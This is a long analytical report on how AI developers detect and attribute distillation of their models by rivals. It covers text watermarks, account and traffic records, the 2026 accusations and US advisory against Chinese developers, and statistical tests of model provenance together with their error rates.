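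Anthropic has the widest coverage of the three. Chang and colleagues say it marks text from Claude models released from August 2026 onward. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists earlier models too, such as Claude Opus 4.5, and says the marks apply when customers use supported models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. For six of the earlier models, the mark may be unreliable if the customer changes the temperature or similar settings.

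Google has used SynthID-Text in Gemini's consumer products since 2024, as *Watermarks Without Verification* notes. Search Engine Journal reports that Google says the mark covers the app and website.

OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published in October 2026, presents text watermarking as a phased response to the EU law. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* that API customers anywhere can choose to have their text watermarked. A developer who plans to distill the model secretly has no reason to choose this, so OpenAI's current policy offers little protection against copying through the API.

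These companies designed their marks to identify AI-written text, and a mark is harder to find after a student has learned it than in the original text. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's detector finds about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false-positive rate of 1%, but this doesn't show whether a student would inherit the mark. textGrain also limits how much the key can restrict the model's word choices, which makes the mark harder to detect (*textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, 2026). Chang and colleagues did not include textGrain among the four watermarks they tested.

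SynthID-Text has been tested on a DeepSeek teacher, so the results may not apply to Claude. Anthropic says that its mark is sparser in factual passages and in code, where there are fewer acceptable words. A student trained mainly on code would probably inherit a weaker trace than one trained on essays. Anthropic also says that the mark contains nothing about the customer, so a match could identify Claude as the source but not the account that collected the text.

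### Text collected before the marks

The main objection to planted marks is that they can't help with outputs collected before the owner deployed them, because the key never influenced that text. By February 2026, Anthropic had accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude, about six months before it announced its text watermark. If the developers trained on Claude's text from before the watermark, it can't confirm that they did, and an investigator has to use account records or one of the comparisons that need no mark.

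This also affects students trained partly on newer text. If a developer collected 95,000 answers before the watermark was added and 5,000 afterwards, only 5% would carry the mark, which is below the level at which WM-Basin worked in the mixing experiment. The student's test result might look like that of a model never trained on the teacher's outputs, even though all 100,000 answers came from the teacher.

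The objection should matter less over time, because developers who want the abilities of the latest models need fresh outputs from them, and new Claude models now carry the mark from launch. It will still matter for teachers with published weights. If the watermark is added only as the model picks each word, anyone can run the model on their own computers without it. Sander and colleagues mention earlier work that trained a watermark into the weights, which could partly solve this problem.

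An owner could also change the key every few months, so that a match would show roughly when the teacher produced the text. But the text a developer collected could then be split among several keys. If it were split equally among ten, each key would mark only 10% of the text, and WM-Basin might detect none of them.

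## Account and traffic records as evidence

The owner of a teacher model may have records of the customers who collected the model's text, even if it can't test a suspect model for a planted mark. Every request to a commercial model comes through an account, and the provider can log the prompt, time, network address and payment details. Investigators can search these logs for signs of bulk collection without querying the suspect model.

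Account and traffic records are arguably stronger evidence than any comparison of models. Two models can resemble each other for other reasons, which an investigator has to rule out, whereas a log records what a customer did. Rewriting the answers before training doesn't change the log. Records can also identify the account holder, which a similarity score can't.

Account and traffic records can show that a developer is collecting a model's outputs before the student model is available to test. Anthropic says it detected a campaign by the Chinese developer MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training. Records can also show uses that leave little trace in a student's writing. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria, and those grades could be used as rewards in reinforcement learning. A student trained this way learns which of its own answers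 score well and may never see Claude's text, so its wording might not become more like Claude's.

### From linked accounts to a named company

Investigators mainly look for patterns across many accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a user prompting Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. One such request is ordinary, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability, suggest that someone is collecting training data.

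Each kind of record supports a different conclusion, and most have possible innocent explanations.

| Record | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared payment details or network addresses | One operator controls the accounts | A reseller or institution serves many separate users |
| Many near-identical prompts | Automated collection | A benchmark, or a business processing documents |
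| Accounts active at coordinated times | One program distributes the requests | Scheduled jobs at a large customer |
| Request data that match a named employee | The employer is involved | False details, or the employee's private use |
| A change in traffic just after a model release | The operator wants the newest model's outputs | Customers upgrading or testing the new model |

Several suspicious patterns in account and traffic records are much harder to explain innocently together than any one alone. But even a complete log ends when the provider sends its answer, so it doesn't show whether the customer trained a model on that answer, used it to evaluate one, sold it or simply read it. An accusation of distillation therefore involves three claims that need separate evidence: that someone collected the outputs, that a particular company was responsible, and that the company trained a particular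 model on them.

### The February 2026 accusations

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The company said this broke its terms of service and its regional restrictions, under which it doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China.

| Company | Exchanges | Stated basis for naming the company |
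|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Request metadata traced the accounts to specific researchers; accounts also shared payment methods and coordinated their timing |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata and infrastructure indicators, with timing that fitted MiniMax's public product roadmap |

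MiniMax accounts for about four fifths of the total and DeepSeek for about 1%, so the headline figure says little about DeepSeek.

Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions and said other companies had in some cases seen the same actors on their own platforms. It did not publish the underlying records, so readers can't tell, for example, whether the match with Moonshot's senior staff came from email addresses, full names or something weaker.

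Other American developers made similar complaints that month. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had systematically collected its models' outputs, and that Google documented similar attempts against Gemini. These reports make it less likely that Anthropic misread its traffic. But all three companies compete with Chinese developers, and Anthropic also used its findings to argue for chip export controls, which it already supported.

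### Alibaba and the September report

The next major accusation was against Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* describes a letter dated June 10, 2026, from Anthropic to the leaders of the US Senate Banking Committee. In the letter, Anthropic said that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between April 22 and June 5. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

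Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, widened the accusations to seven Chinese developers and gave much larger numbers.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges attributed to it |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
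| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

It gave no totals for the other two, SenseTime and MiniMax. The Alibaba figure and the one in the June letter cover overlapping periods, so they can't be added. The totals also can't be used to rank the companies by intensity. Moonshot's is nearly twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek's covers only two weeks.

#### Why exchanges are not training examples

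The number of exchanges can greatly overstate how much of Claude's text entered a training set. Anthropic attributed to Zhipu more than 3 million exchanges made over ten days in June, but says most of them were used to clean up outputs Zhipu had already collected.

Anthropic says Moonshot also secretly used Claude to answer some Kimi customers' requests, forwarding almost 300,000 in one ten-day period. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges, and Anthropic says Moonshot built a system to turn them into training data. But every forwarded request appears in Claude's logs, whether or not Moonshot kept the answer.

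If this allegation is true, an investigator who sent test prompts to Moonshot's online service during that period might have received answers from Claude itself. Those answers would match Claude's outputs extremely closely even if Kimi had never trained on Claude's text. The investigator can avoid this problem by running the model directly if its weights are published.

#### Resellers complicate attribution

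Many people in China reach American models through resellers. In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) lists professors, students, developers and hobbyists among the customers, and says some resellers sell logs of customers' conversations to model developers. A group of suspicious accounts may therefore serve many unrelated people. Anthropic found that some of the accounts it linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

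Reselling logs can also hide a company's involvement. Anthropic says SenseTime bought conversations with Claude from data vendors and included them in its training data. The provider's records would show who had those conversations, but not which developer later bought them. A search of the logs can therefore attribute too much traffic to one company and miss another completely.

#### Evidence of training use

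The September report contains stronger claims about training than the February one. Anthropic states that Alibaba converted Claude's reasoning into training data and used it for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Anthropic is more cautious about Zhipu, which it says "likely" used Claude's outputs throughout its training process.

Prompts can sometimes provide evidence of training, because developers also use Claude to write software. Anthropic says SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation pipeline and to launch and monitor training runs. If those requests included code that loaded Claude's answers into a named model's training run, they would be close to direct evidence that the model was trained on those answers. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its systems for developing models, but Anthropic does not say whether its claim about Qwen is based on such requests. Anthropic has not published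 the requests either, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

### The joint US advisory

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

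Unlike Anthropic's February account, the advisory links specific teacher models to specific students. For example, the agencies allege that Moonshot used GPT-4o to train Kimi-K2 and Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi-K3. These allegations concern training, not just collection, but the section containing them includes no logs, account identifiers or test results.

The agencies may have evidence they can't publish, including records from several providers, but their advisory repeats some of the companies' own accusations without separately confirming them. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the advisory cites industry disclosures about networks of fraudulent accounts. The advisory also includes a claim Anthropic had published in February, that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours.

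Some of its details are also hard to reconcile. The NSA, CISA and FBI say DeepSeek collected data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, and they date R1's release to early 2025. Their list of teachers includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, too late to have contributed to the original R1. The agencies may have meant later updates of R1 and V3, but both teachers would still fall outside the stated period. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-OSS-20B, whose weights anyone can download, so distilling it would not require access to an American company's service.

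The case studies that Anthropic published the same month also don't support the claim about Kimi-K3, though Anthropic is the company best placed to confirm it. Anthropic says only one of the cases involved Fable or its more powerful Mythos models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is Zhipu's, which Zhipu abandoned. Its account of Moonshot mainly concerns Claude Opus. The published cases are only a selection, so they don't disprove the agencies' claim.

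The agencies say the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than some headlines suggest. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) points out that being aware of the campaigns is not the same as directing them, and SecureWorld found no direct evidence of state direction in the advisory.

### No published comparison of outputs

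None of these accusations publicly relies on comparing a suspect model's outputs with the teacher's. Anthropic bases its attributions on accounts, network data and the content of requests, and the agencies give no output comparison for the teacher–student pairs they name. The similarity methods and the records have so far produced separate evidence. For instance, Rawat and colleagues' likelihood tests linked DeepSeek-R1 most closely to o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview, but the advisory lists neither as a teacher of R1.

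Combining account and traffic records with a likelihood test would make a stronger case for distillation. A provider could run the test on the logged answers, using unsent prompts and other developers' models for comparison. A positive result would be evidence that the suspect model was trained on those answers, which logs alone cannot show. An independent auditor could run the test without publishing customers' conversations.

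Independent review matters more for records than for output comparisons, because only the accusing provider can search its logs, while anyone can send the same prompts to two public models. Providers have legitimate reasons not to publish their logs, including customers' privacy and the risk of revealing how detection works. But an accused company can't answer a claim about particular accounts without knowing which accounts they are.

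Mistakes can also harm customers who aren't distilling. The agencies recommend that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, and SecureWorld notes that the provider wouldn't tell the account holder. It adds that traffic from a legitimate heavy user, or from a researcher running benchmarks, can resemble a distillation campaign. The Next Web points out that a customer the provider wrongly suspects would get worse answers and have no way to know.

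### Replies and doubts

The Next Web reports that none of the six companies named in the advisory responded to requests for comment. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The Foreign Ministry dismissed them as "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026).

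China's Ministry of Commerce gave a longer reply, reported in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a common and neutral technique, and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. It also threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese developers. The comparison with American companies bears more on whether distillation is wrong than on whether these companies used fraudulent accounts. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology noticed a similar tension in an earlier statement. In its introduction to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the center notes that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that both countries widely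 use the technique.

The earlier statement concerned Kimi K3, the most contested case. In July 2026, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5. Chow reports in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (2026) that he presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3, and that AI researchers disagreed about whether the release dates left enough time to distill Fable. Moonshot employee Randy Xian mocked the claim, writing that Fable became public on July 1 and K3 launched on July 15, so Moonshot would have had to train a new frontier model in 15 days. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, also quotes experts who called the accusations "political" and "reckless".

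Xian's argument makes it unlikely that Fable shaped most of K3's training, but Fable could still have played a smaller role. A developer can add a teacher's answers in a final round of fine-tuning, which takes far less time than training a large model from scratch. The window may also have been longer than 15 days. Uren reports that Anthropic announced on June 30 that it would restore access to Fable after the government lifted export controls, so some customers had evidently used it before. These dates make distillation from Fable possible but are not evidence that it happened.

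How much the suspect models gained is even less certain. The number of exchanges doesn't establish that distillation is the "critical core" of the companies' development, as the NSA, CISA and FBI infer from the campaigns' scale and sophistication. Large language models train on trillions of tokens, so billions of tokens from American models could be a small share of the training data, but they could still matter a great deal if the developer used them late in training to teach reasoning or coding. Anthropic says its own research produced significant improvements from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but its report gives no figures. Kratsios himself has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Only the accused developers could measure the effect,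 by retraining their models without the disputed data.

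## Whether similarity comes from copying or from shared causes

Before treating similarity as evidence of copying, an investigator needs to know how alike two models would be if neither had learned from the other. Zhang, Safronov and Martin assume that independently trained models are less likely than derived ones to share fine-grained patterns of behaviour. That is probably true on average, but an accusation concerns one pair, and some independently trained models are more alike than a model and its descendant.

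Two models can become similar in at least five ways without one being distilled from the other. They may have trained on the same data, started from the same base model, absorbed chatbot text from the public web, or learned from the same third model. They may also give the same answers simply because both are good at the task.

### Convergence on the same answers, including wrong ones

Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared correct answers, but they are also common among unrelated models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the average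 was 42%, compared with 13% by chance, and every pair of models exceeded the chance level.

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer agreed more often on wrong answers. Pairs of accurate models also agreed more often, even after controlling for a shared developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy, and harder questions explained little of it. This is a problem for distillation cases because the suspected models are often among the most capable available.

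Models can share a mistake because the wrong answer is tempting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because it looked attractive. A mistake that a suspect model shares with a teacher is therefore weak evidence of copying unless unrelated models of similar ability rarely make it.

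One pair of models in Kim and colleagues' data is hard to explain by convergence. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, about 22% of the total. Two Llama models, one apparently built on a close relative of the other, agreed on 97% of theirs. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the Google and Writer models. An undisclosed link or an error in the leaderboard's data seems more likely than coincidence, but the scores can't show which.

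Free text has a similar problem. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that models from different families often give very similar answers to open-ended prompts. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) showed in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this finding depends heavily on the baseline. Answers to the same prompt had a median embedding cosine of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and to a thief, and 20% to 32% of those pairs were above the original study's threshold of 0.8. That threshold looks very high if the baseline is instead answers to different prompts, which had a median of about 0.11.

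Pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas, so some convergence remained. Even a choice that seems arbitrary may not distinguish one model from another. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models, and 80.5% of them included a river. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models could all have learned the comparison from human writing.

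### Common training data and common base models

In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) measured how similarity varies with the relationship between models. They gave 250 short prompts to 32 models with published weights. Most of the prompts were unfinished statements such as "The capital of Burkina Faso is". For each prompt, they took the 20 tokens that a layer near the end of the model ranked highest as the next token. They then calculated the Jaccard overlap between two models' sets and averaged it over all the prompts.

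The corrected column subtracts the overlap between the two models' tokens for different prompts, which mostly reflects a shared vocabulary.

| How the two models are related | Average overlap | Corrected | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained independently on identical data | 0.48 | 0.35 | 3 |
| Fine-tune and its base model | 0.39 | 0.33 | 3 |
| Two sizes of model from one family | 0.38 | 0.28 | 36 |
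| Successive generations from one developer | 0.37 | 0.25 | 30 |
| No relationship on record | 0.22 | 0.17 | 418 |

The models in the first row are three sizes of Pythia, a family built for research. They were trained on the same text, a collection called the Pile, but they share no weights, and none was trained on another's outputs. On average, they were still more alike than the fine-tuned models and their bases were. Each average comes from only three pairs, so the order might change with other models.

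The Pythia models also share a developer and a training recipe, so Wu and colleagues looked at models that other groups had trained on the Pile. They compared the models' final outputs and found that the corrected overlap with Pythia was 0.35 for Cerebras-GPT, which uses a different tokenizer, and 0.43 for RWKV, which has a different kind of architecture. Pairs with no documented relationship averaged 0.15.

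Convergence on correct answers can't explain all of this similarity, because some of it appears before the models can predict many correct answers. After 0.7% of their training, two Pythia models already had a corrected overlap of 0.25. At that point, the right answer was among the top 20 tokens for only 2% of the factual prompts.

#### Why no threshold works

The three fine-tunes in the table are students of DeepSeek-R1, each compared with its base model. The overlap was 0.57 for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student, 0.31 for the 7-billion-parameter one and 0.29 for the Llama student. The Pythia pairs scored up to 0.51, and GPT-2 and OPT, which come from different companies but have related training data, scored 0.40.

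A threshold of 0.55 would flag none of these independently trained pairs, but it would flag only one of the three fine-tunes. A threshold of 0.28 would flag all three fine-tunes, but also Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT. No threshold between these two classifies every case correctly. Wu and colleagues therefore treat their averages as reference ranges and advise against using them to decide individual cases.

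Sharing a model family can also matter less than expected. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested 15 models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, so most of the correlation remained even when the models came from different families.

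### Shared teachers and chatbot text on the web

The other two innocent causes have less evidence behind them. If two developers each train a student on GPT-OSS's answers, the students may resemble each other although neither learned from the other. TokenPrint reports a hint of this effect: the closest match to DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter Qwen student was another R1 student (0.47), just ahead of its own base model (0.46). But the two students also have closely related base models, and a difference of 0.01 is too small to separate these explanations.

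Wu and colleagues also compared 13 smaller models with DeepSeek-V3, the model family that DeepSeek built R1 from. They measured how often each model's first choice of token matched V3's. Qwen3-14B, which is not one of DeepSeek's distilled students, matched 86% of the time, compared with 85% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen student of R1 and 79% for the Llama student. As a group, the students' match rates did not differ significantly from those of the other models (p = 0.13). Wu and colleagues attribute the high match rates of several other models to data that Chinese developers have in common, though they did not test this.

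The Llama student's base model, Llama-3.1-8B, matched V3 only 69% of the time, 10 percentage points less than the student did. Raw agreement would have ranked Qwen3 as the stronger suspect, but subtracting the base model's score shows that the student moved toward V3. This is only one pair, though, and some of the movement might come from training on any similar material.

Chatbot text on the web is harder to control for, because few people know how much of it a given model was trained on. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect human answers to three prompts. They suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, so they did not use the answers as a human baseline. A developer who collects training text from across the web has much less control over its source than they had.

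In this case a test could correctly find that the suspect learned from the teacher's text, and an investigator could still wrongly conclude that the suspect's developer had queried the teacher. Planted marks don't solve this problem. The decoy keys that Chang and colleagues use can rule out ordinary resemblance, but they can't rule out that the suspect picked up the marks from a public dataset.

### Models without a teacher that resembled the others more

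If distillation were a major reason models are alike, models with a known teacher might resemble the rest more than models trained from scratch do. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) preregistered a hypothesis of this kind and then tested it on 14 small models.

For each of 33 kinds of fact, such as a person's mother tongue or a product's manufacturer, he found the direction in a model's internal activity that best separates true statements from false ones. He then calculated the cosines between these directions within each model and compared the resulting patterns across models. Like SAC, this method compares models by the relations within each one. After correction for measurement noise, the average agreement between models was 0.80, and all 91 pairs of models showed some agreement.

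| Model | Documented training | Average agreement with the other 13 | Rank of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | No teacher | 0.817 | 5 |
| OLMo-2-1B | No teacher | 0.804 | 7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Distilled | 0.789 | 9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Distilled | 0.779 | 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Distilled | 0.761 | 13 |

The two models without a teacher ranked above the distilled ones, so the result did not support the hypothesis. TinyLlama and Llama-3.2-1B make the cleanest comparison because they have nearly the same size and architecture.

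Vicidomini concludes that distillation from a 70-billion-parameter teacher left "no measurable trace on this property". The test doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because it didn't include the teachers. Llama-3.2-1B might closely resemble its own teacher without resembling Phi-2 or Granite. The differences between the averages are also small, and the test used internal activity in models with no more than about 3 billion parameters. The result is still good evidence that models can have very similar internal relations without a shared teacher, so a high relational score is not by itself a sign of distillation.

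### An exact test from the order of the training data

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests for a pattern that an independently trained model could match only by luck, rather than estimating how similar such models usually are. A palimpsest is a manuscript that someone has erased and written over, leaving faint traces of the earlier text. Language models likewise keep traces of their training text, and they memorize text from late in training slightly better than text from early in training.

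Developers normally shuffle their training data at random, so a model's owner can use the order of the examples to test whether a suspect model is independent of the owner's training run. The owner calculates the rank correlation ρ between the probability the suspect assigns to each training example and the example's position in the run. Under the null hypothesis that the suspect is independent, the actual order is just one of many equally likely shuffles, and ρ should be close to zero.

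This holds even if the suspect trained on exactly the same data, because the same text in a separately shuffled order gives no information about the owner's order. Similar ability or architecture can't produce the correlation either. For n examples, the owner gets a p-value by comparing

t = ρ √((n − 2) / (1 − ρ²))

with a t-distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. Suppose ρ is only 0.01. With 1,000 examples, t is about 0.3 and the result could easily be luck. With 100,000 examples, t is about 3.2 and p is about 0.0008. Real correlations are typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. Some texts are naturally more predictable than others, and subtracting the log-probabilities that an independent model gives removes much of this noise. This reduced the number of queries needed by about a factor of ten.

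Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo models and got p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but six. They also found an apparent labelling mistake. A Pythia model published as trained on the deduplicated Pile matched the order of the original Pile instead, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

They also showed that shared data can make an ordinary comparison misleading. Pythia-1.4b chose the same next token as a sibling trained separately on the same data with duplicates removed 80% of the time, but matched one of its own fine-tunes only 77% of the time. With the usual control models, the agreement test of Nikolić and colleagues gave p ≈ 0.00001 for the siblings, which would have wrongly identified one as a descendant of the other. Testing each sibling against the other's training order gave p-values of 0.15 and 0.96, neither of which suggested a link.

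#### What access it needs

The owner needs a record of the order in which the model saw its training examples. Few companies would publish that record, but Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing part of it, such as the relative order of Wikipedia articles, to an outside auditor.

The owner also needs the suspect's token probabilities for those examples. If the suspect returns only text, the owner can estimate these probabilities by giving it the start of an example and checking whether it produces the right next token. With 3 million examples and one attempt at each, this gave a p-value of 0.00016 for an OLMo model. The researchers estimated that querying a model on 64 million tokens of examples would cost about $180 at May 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini.

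An owner who can't query the suspect model can test text it has already produced. One method counts matches between that text and different parts of the training data, but it needs several hundred thousand tokens. Another retrains the last part of the owner's model on reshuffled data and checks whether the original assigns the suspect's text a higher probability than the retrained copies do. This method can work with a few hundred tokens, but retraining a large model takes a lot of compute.

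#### Descent and distillation

The suspect models in these experiments inherited the owner's weights, which carry traces of the training order. A distilled student is trained only on the teacher's outputs. Those outputs depend slightly on which training data the teacher retained best, so in principle the student isn't independent of the teacher's training run, and the test could reject the null hypothesis. But a rejection wouldn't show whether the developer had reused the weights or trained on the outputs.

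The trace in a student would probably be very weak. Even on text generated directly by a Pythia model, the matching test needed hundreds of thousands of tokens to give consistently low p-values. The test can therefore miss distillation, though a positive result is strong evidence of some link, most likely shared weights. Alibaba could plausibly use the test to confirm that DeepSeek's Qwen student descends from Qwen, but DeepSeek is much less likely to be able to use it to show that R1 was the teacher.

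### How many flagged models were really distilled

The chance that a flagged model is a student depends on the test's error rates and on how common students are among the suspects. Suppose 10 of 100 suspects were distilled from the teacher and a test flags 90% of students. It flags 9 students, plus some of the 90 models that were not distilled from the teacher.

| False-positive rate | Students flagged | Innocent models flagged, on average | Share of flagged models that are students |
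|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 9 | 13.5 | 40% |
| 5% | 9 | 4.5 | 67% |
| 1% | 9 | 0.9 | 91% |

The first row matters because many methods, including SCOUT, have had too few trials to firmly rule out a rate that high.

If only one suspect in 100 were a student, the share of flagged models that are actually students would fall to about 15% at a 5% false-positive rate and 48% at 1%. Accusations are therefore much weaker when investigators test every model on the market than when they test a few models that account records already implicate.

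The false-positive rate can vary between groups of suspects. A test might flag 1% of randomly chosen public models but far more of those that share the teacher's training data. A threshold set using some teachers can also fail on students of other teachers. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises existing provenance methods for lacking provable control over such errors. It proposes a procedure that repeatedly tests for significantly similar models and removes them until none remain. The removed models form the set of possible sources, which is designed to include every true source with a chosen probability. The paper covers models derived from other released base models, so its guarantee doesn't automatically extend to teachers that supplied only text.

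Combining two tests helps only if they make different mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim, and it also applies to two tests that flag the same innocent model:

joint rate = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the tests' false-positive rates and ρ is now the correlation between their errors. If both rates are 5% and the errors are uncorrelated, both tests wrongly flag 0.25% of innocent models. If the correlation is 0.5, they wrongly flag 2.6%. Suppose the two tests together catch 8 of the 10 students in the example. The share of flagged models that are students would be about 97% with uncorrelated errors, but 77% with correlated ones. Word overlap and embedding cosine could easily have correlated errors, because shared training data can raise both. A log of who queried the teacher is much less likely to be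 wrong for the same reason.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

Each innocent explanation calls for a different comparison.

| Innocent explanation | Useful control | Evidence that would still suggest distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Common base model | The suspect's base or an earlier checkpoint | Resemblance that appeared after that checkpoint |
| Common training data | Models that other developers trained on the same data | More resemblance to the teacher than those models show |
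| Convergence on good answers | Unrelated models of similar ability | Shared mistakes that those models seldom make |
| Shared intermediate teacher | The intermediate teacher and its other students | A clearly closer match to the accused teacher |
| Chatbot text on the web | Comparable answers that the teacher never sent to the suspected accounts | The suspect finds the answers it allegedly received unusually probable |

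The last control is the most useful for showing that a developer collected the outputs directly, but it requires the teacher's logs and works only if the logged answers never appeared publicly. It also can't rule out that a reseller passed the answers on.

To test whether a detection method can make these distinctions, a researcher could train four versions of the same base model with the same questions and training settings. The first would learn from human-written answers, the second from a mixture of public chatbot text, the third from another teacher and the fourth from the accused teacher. This would extend Chen and Du's shadow-model test to additional kinds of innocent training. If the method flagged the second or third version as well as the fourth, the researcher would know which innocent cause it confuses with distillation from the accused teacher.

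When the suspected model is commercial, an outside investigator usually doesn't know its training data well enough to build matching controls. The accused developer knows the data and could let an independent auditor search it for the teacher's answers and trace how they got into it.

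## Whether rewriting or later training erases the evidence

An investigator can also wrongly clear a model that learned from the teacher. The student's developer may have rewritten the training text, compressed the model or trained it further before release. Researchers disagree about whether these steps can remove every sign of the teacher while the student keeps what it learned. Settling this requires experiments that measure both those signs and the student's ability, but many measure only one.

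### When the investigator can't see the teacher's reasoning

Rawat and colleagues identified DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher of all seven of its public students when they used its full output, including its reasoning, but of none when they used only its final answers. Random guessing among the ten candidates would be right 10% of the time, so relying on the final answers systematically favoured the wrong teachers.

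Both tests used the same students and differed only in how much of the teacher's output the investigator saw. On one set of mathematics prompts, R1's responses averaged 3,578 words including reasoning and 225 words excluding it, so the final answers made up about 6% of the text. The students had also learned to reason at length before answering, so they probably assigned a lower probability to R1's final answers alone than to another candidate's text that began with reasoning.

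This is a serious problem for outsiders who investigate closed models. OpenAI's o1 doesn't show its original reasoning, and Rawat and colleagues warn that this systematically lowers its score. So o1 could still be a teacher of GPT-OSS despite ranking low among the candidates.

Hiding a teacher model's reasoning doesn't prevent distillation. Chang and colleagues cite research in which student models trained on reasoning reconstructed from answers and short summaries gained much of the benefit of training on the original traces. Even the teacher's owner then doesn't have the exact text the student trained on.

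### When the teacher followed unusual instructions

A teacher's style depends partly on its instructions, which the investigator may not know. Rawat and colleagues trained four students on solutions that Llama-3.3-70B wrote in a specialised format from an earlier mathematics project. When they compared the students with Llama's ordinary answers, the likelihood shift identified Llama as the teacher of only two. It had identified the teacher every time when the training data was written with default instructions.

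They then gave each candidate teacher a few examples of the student's own writing so the candidates would answer in a similar style. This raised the count to three of four. The improvement comes from a single student, and Llama's share of the individual score comparisons rose only from 65.9% to 67.1%.

The effect on ability was mixed. The two Qwen students did slightly better on both math benchmarks than students trained on Llama's default answers to the same collection of problems. But the Llama student solved only 41% of the harder problems, compared with 54% for the Llama student trained on the default answers.

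Sentence patterns still point to the teacher without formatting, even in short excerpts. Jang and colleagues measured how far students shifted towards their teachers. In the first 500 characters of unformatted answers, the shift was on average 92% as large as in the first 2,000 characters with formatting. However, they removed the formatting after training, so a student trained on reformatted text might shift less.

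### When another model rewrote the training text

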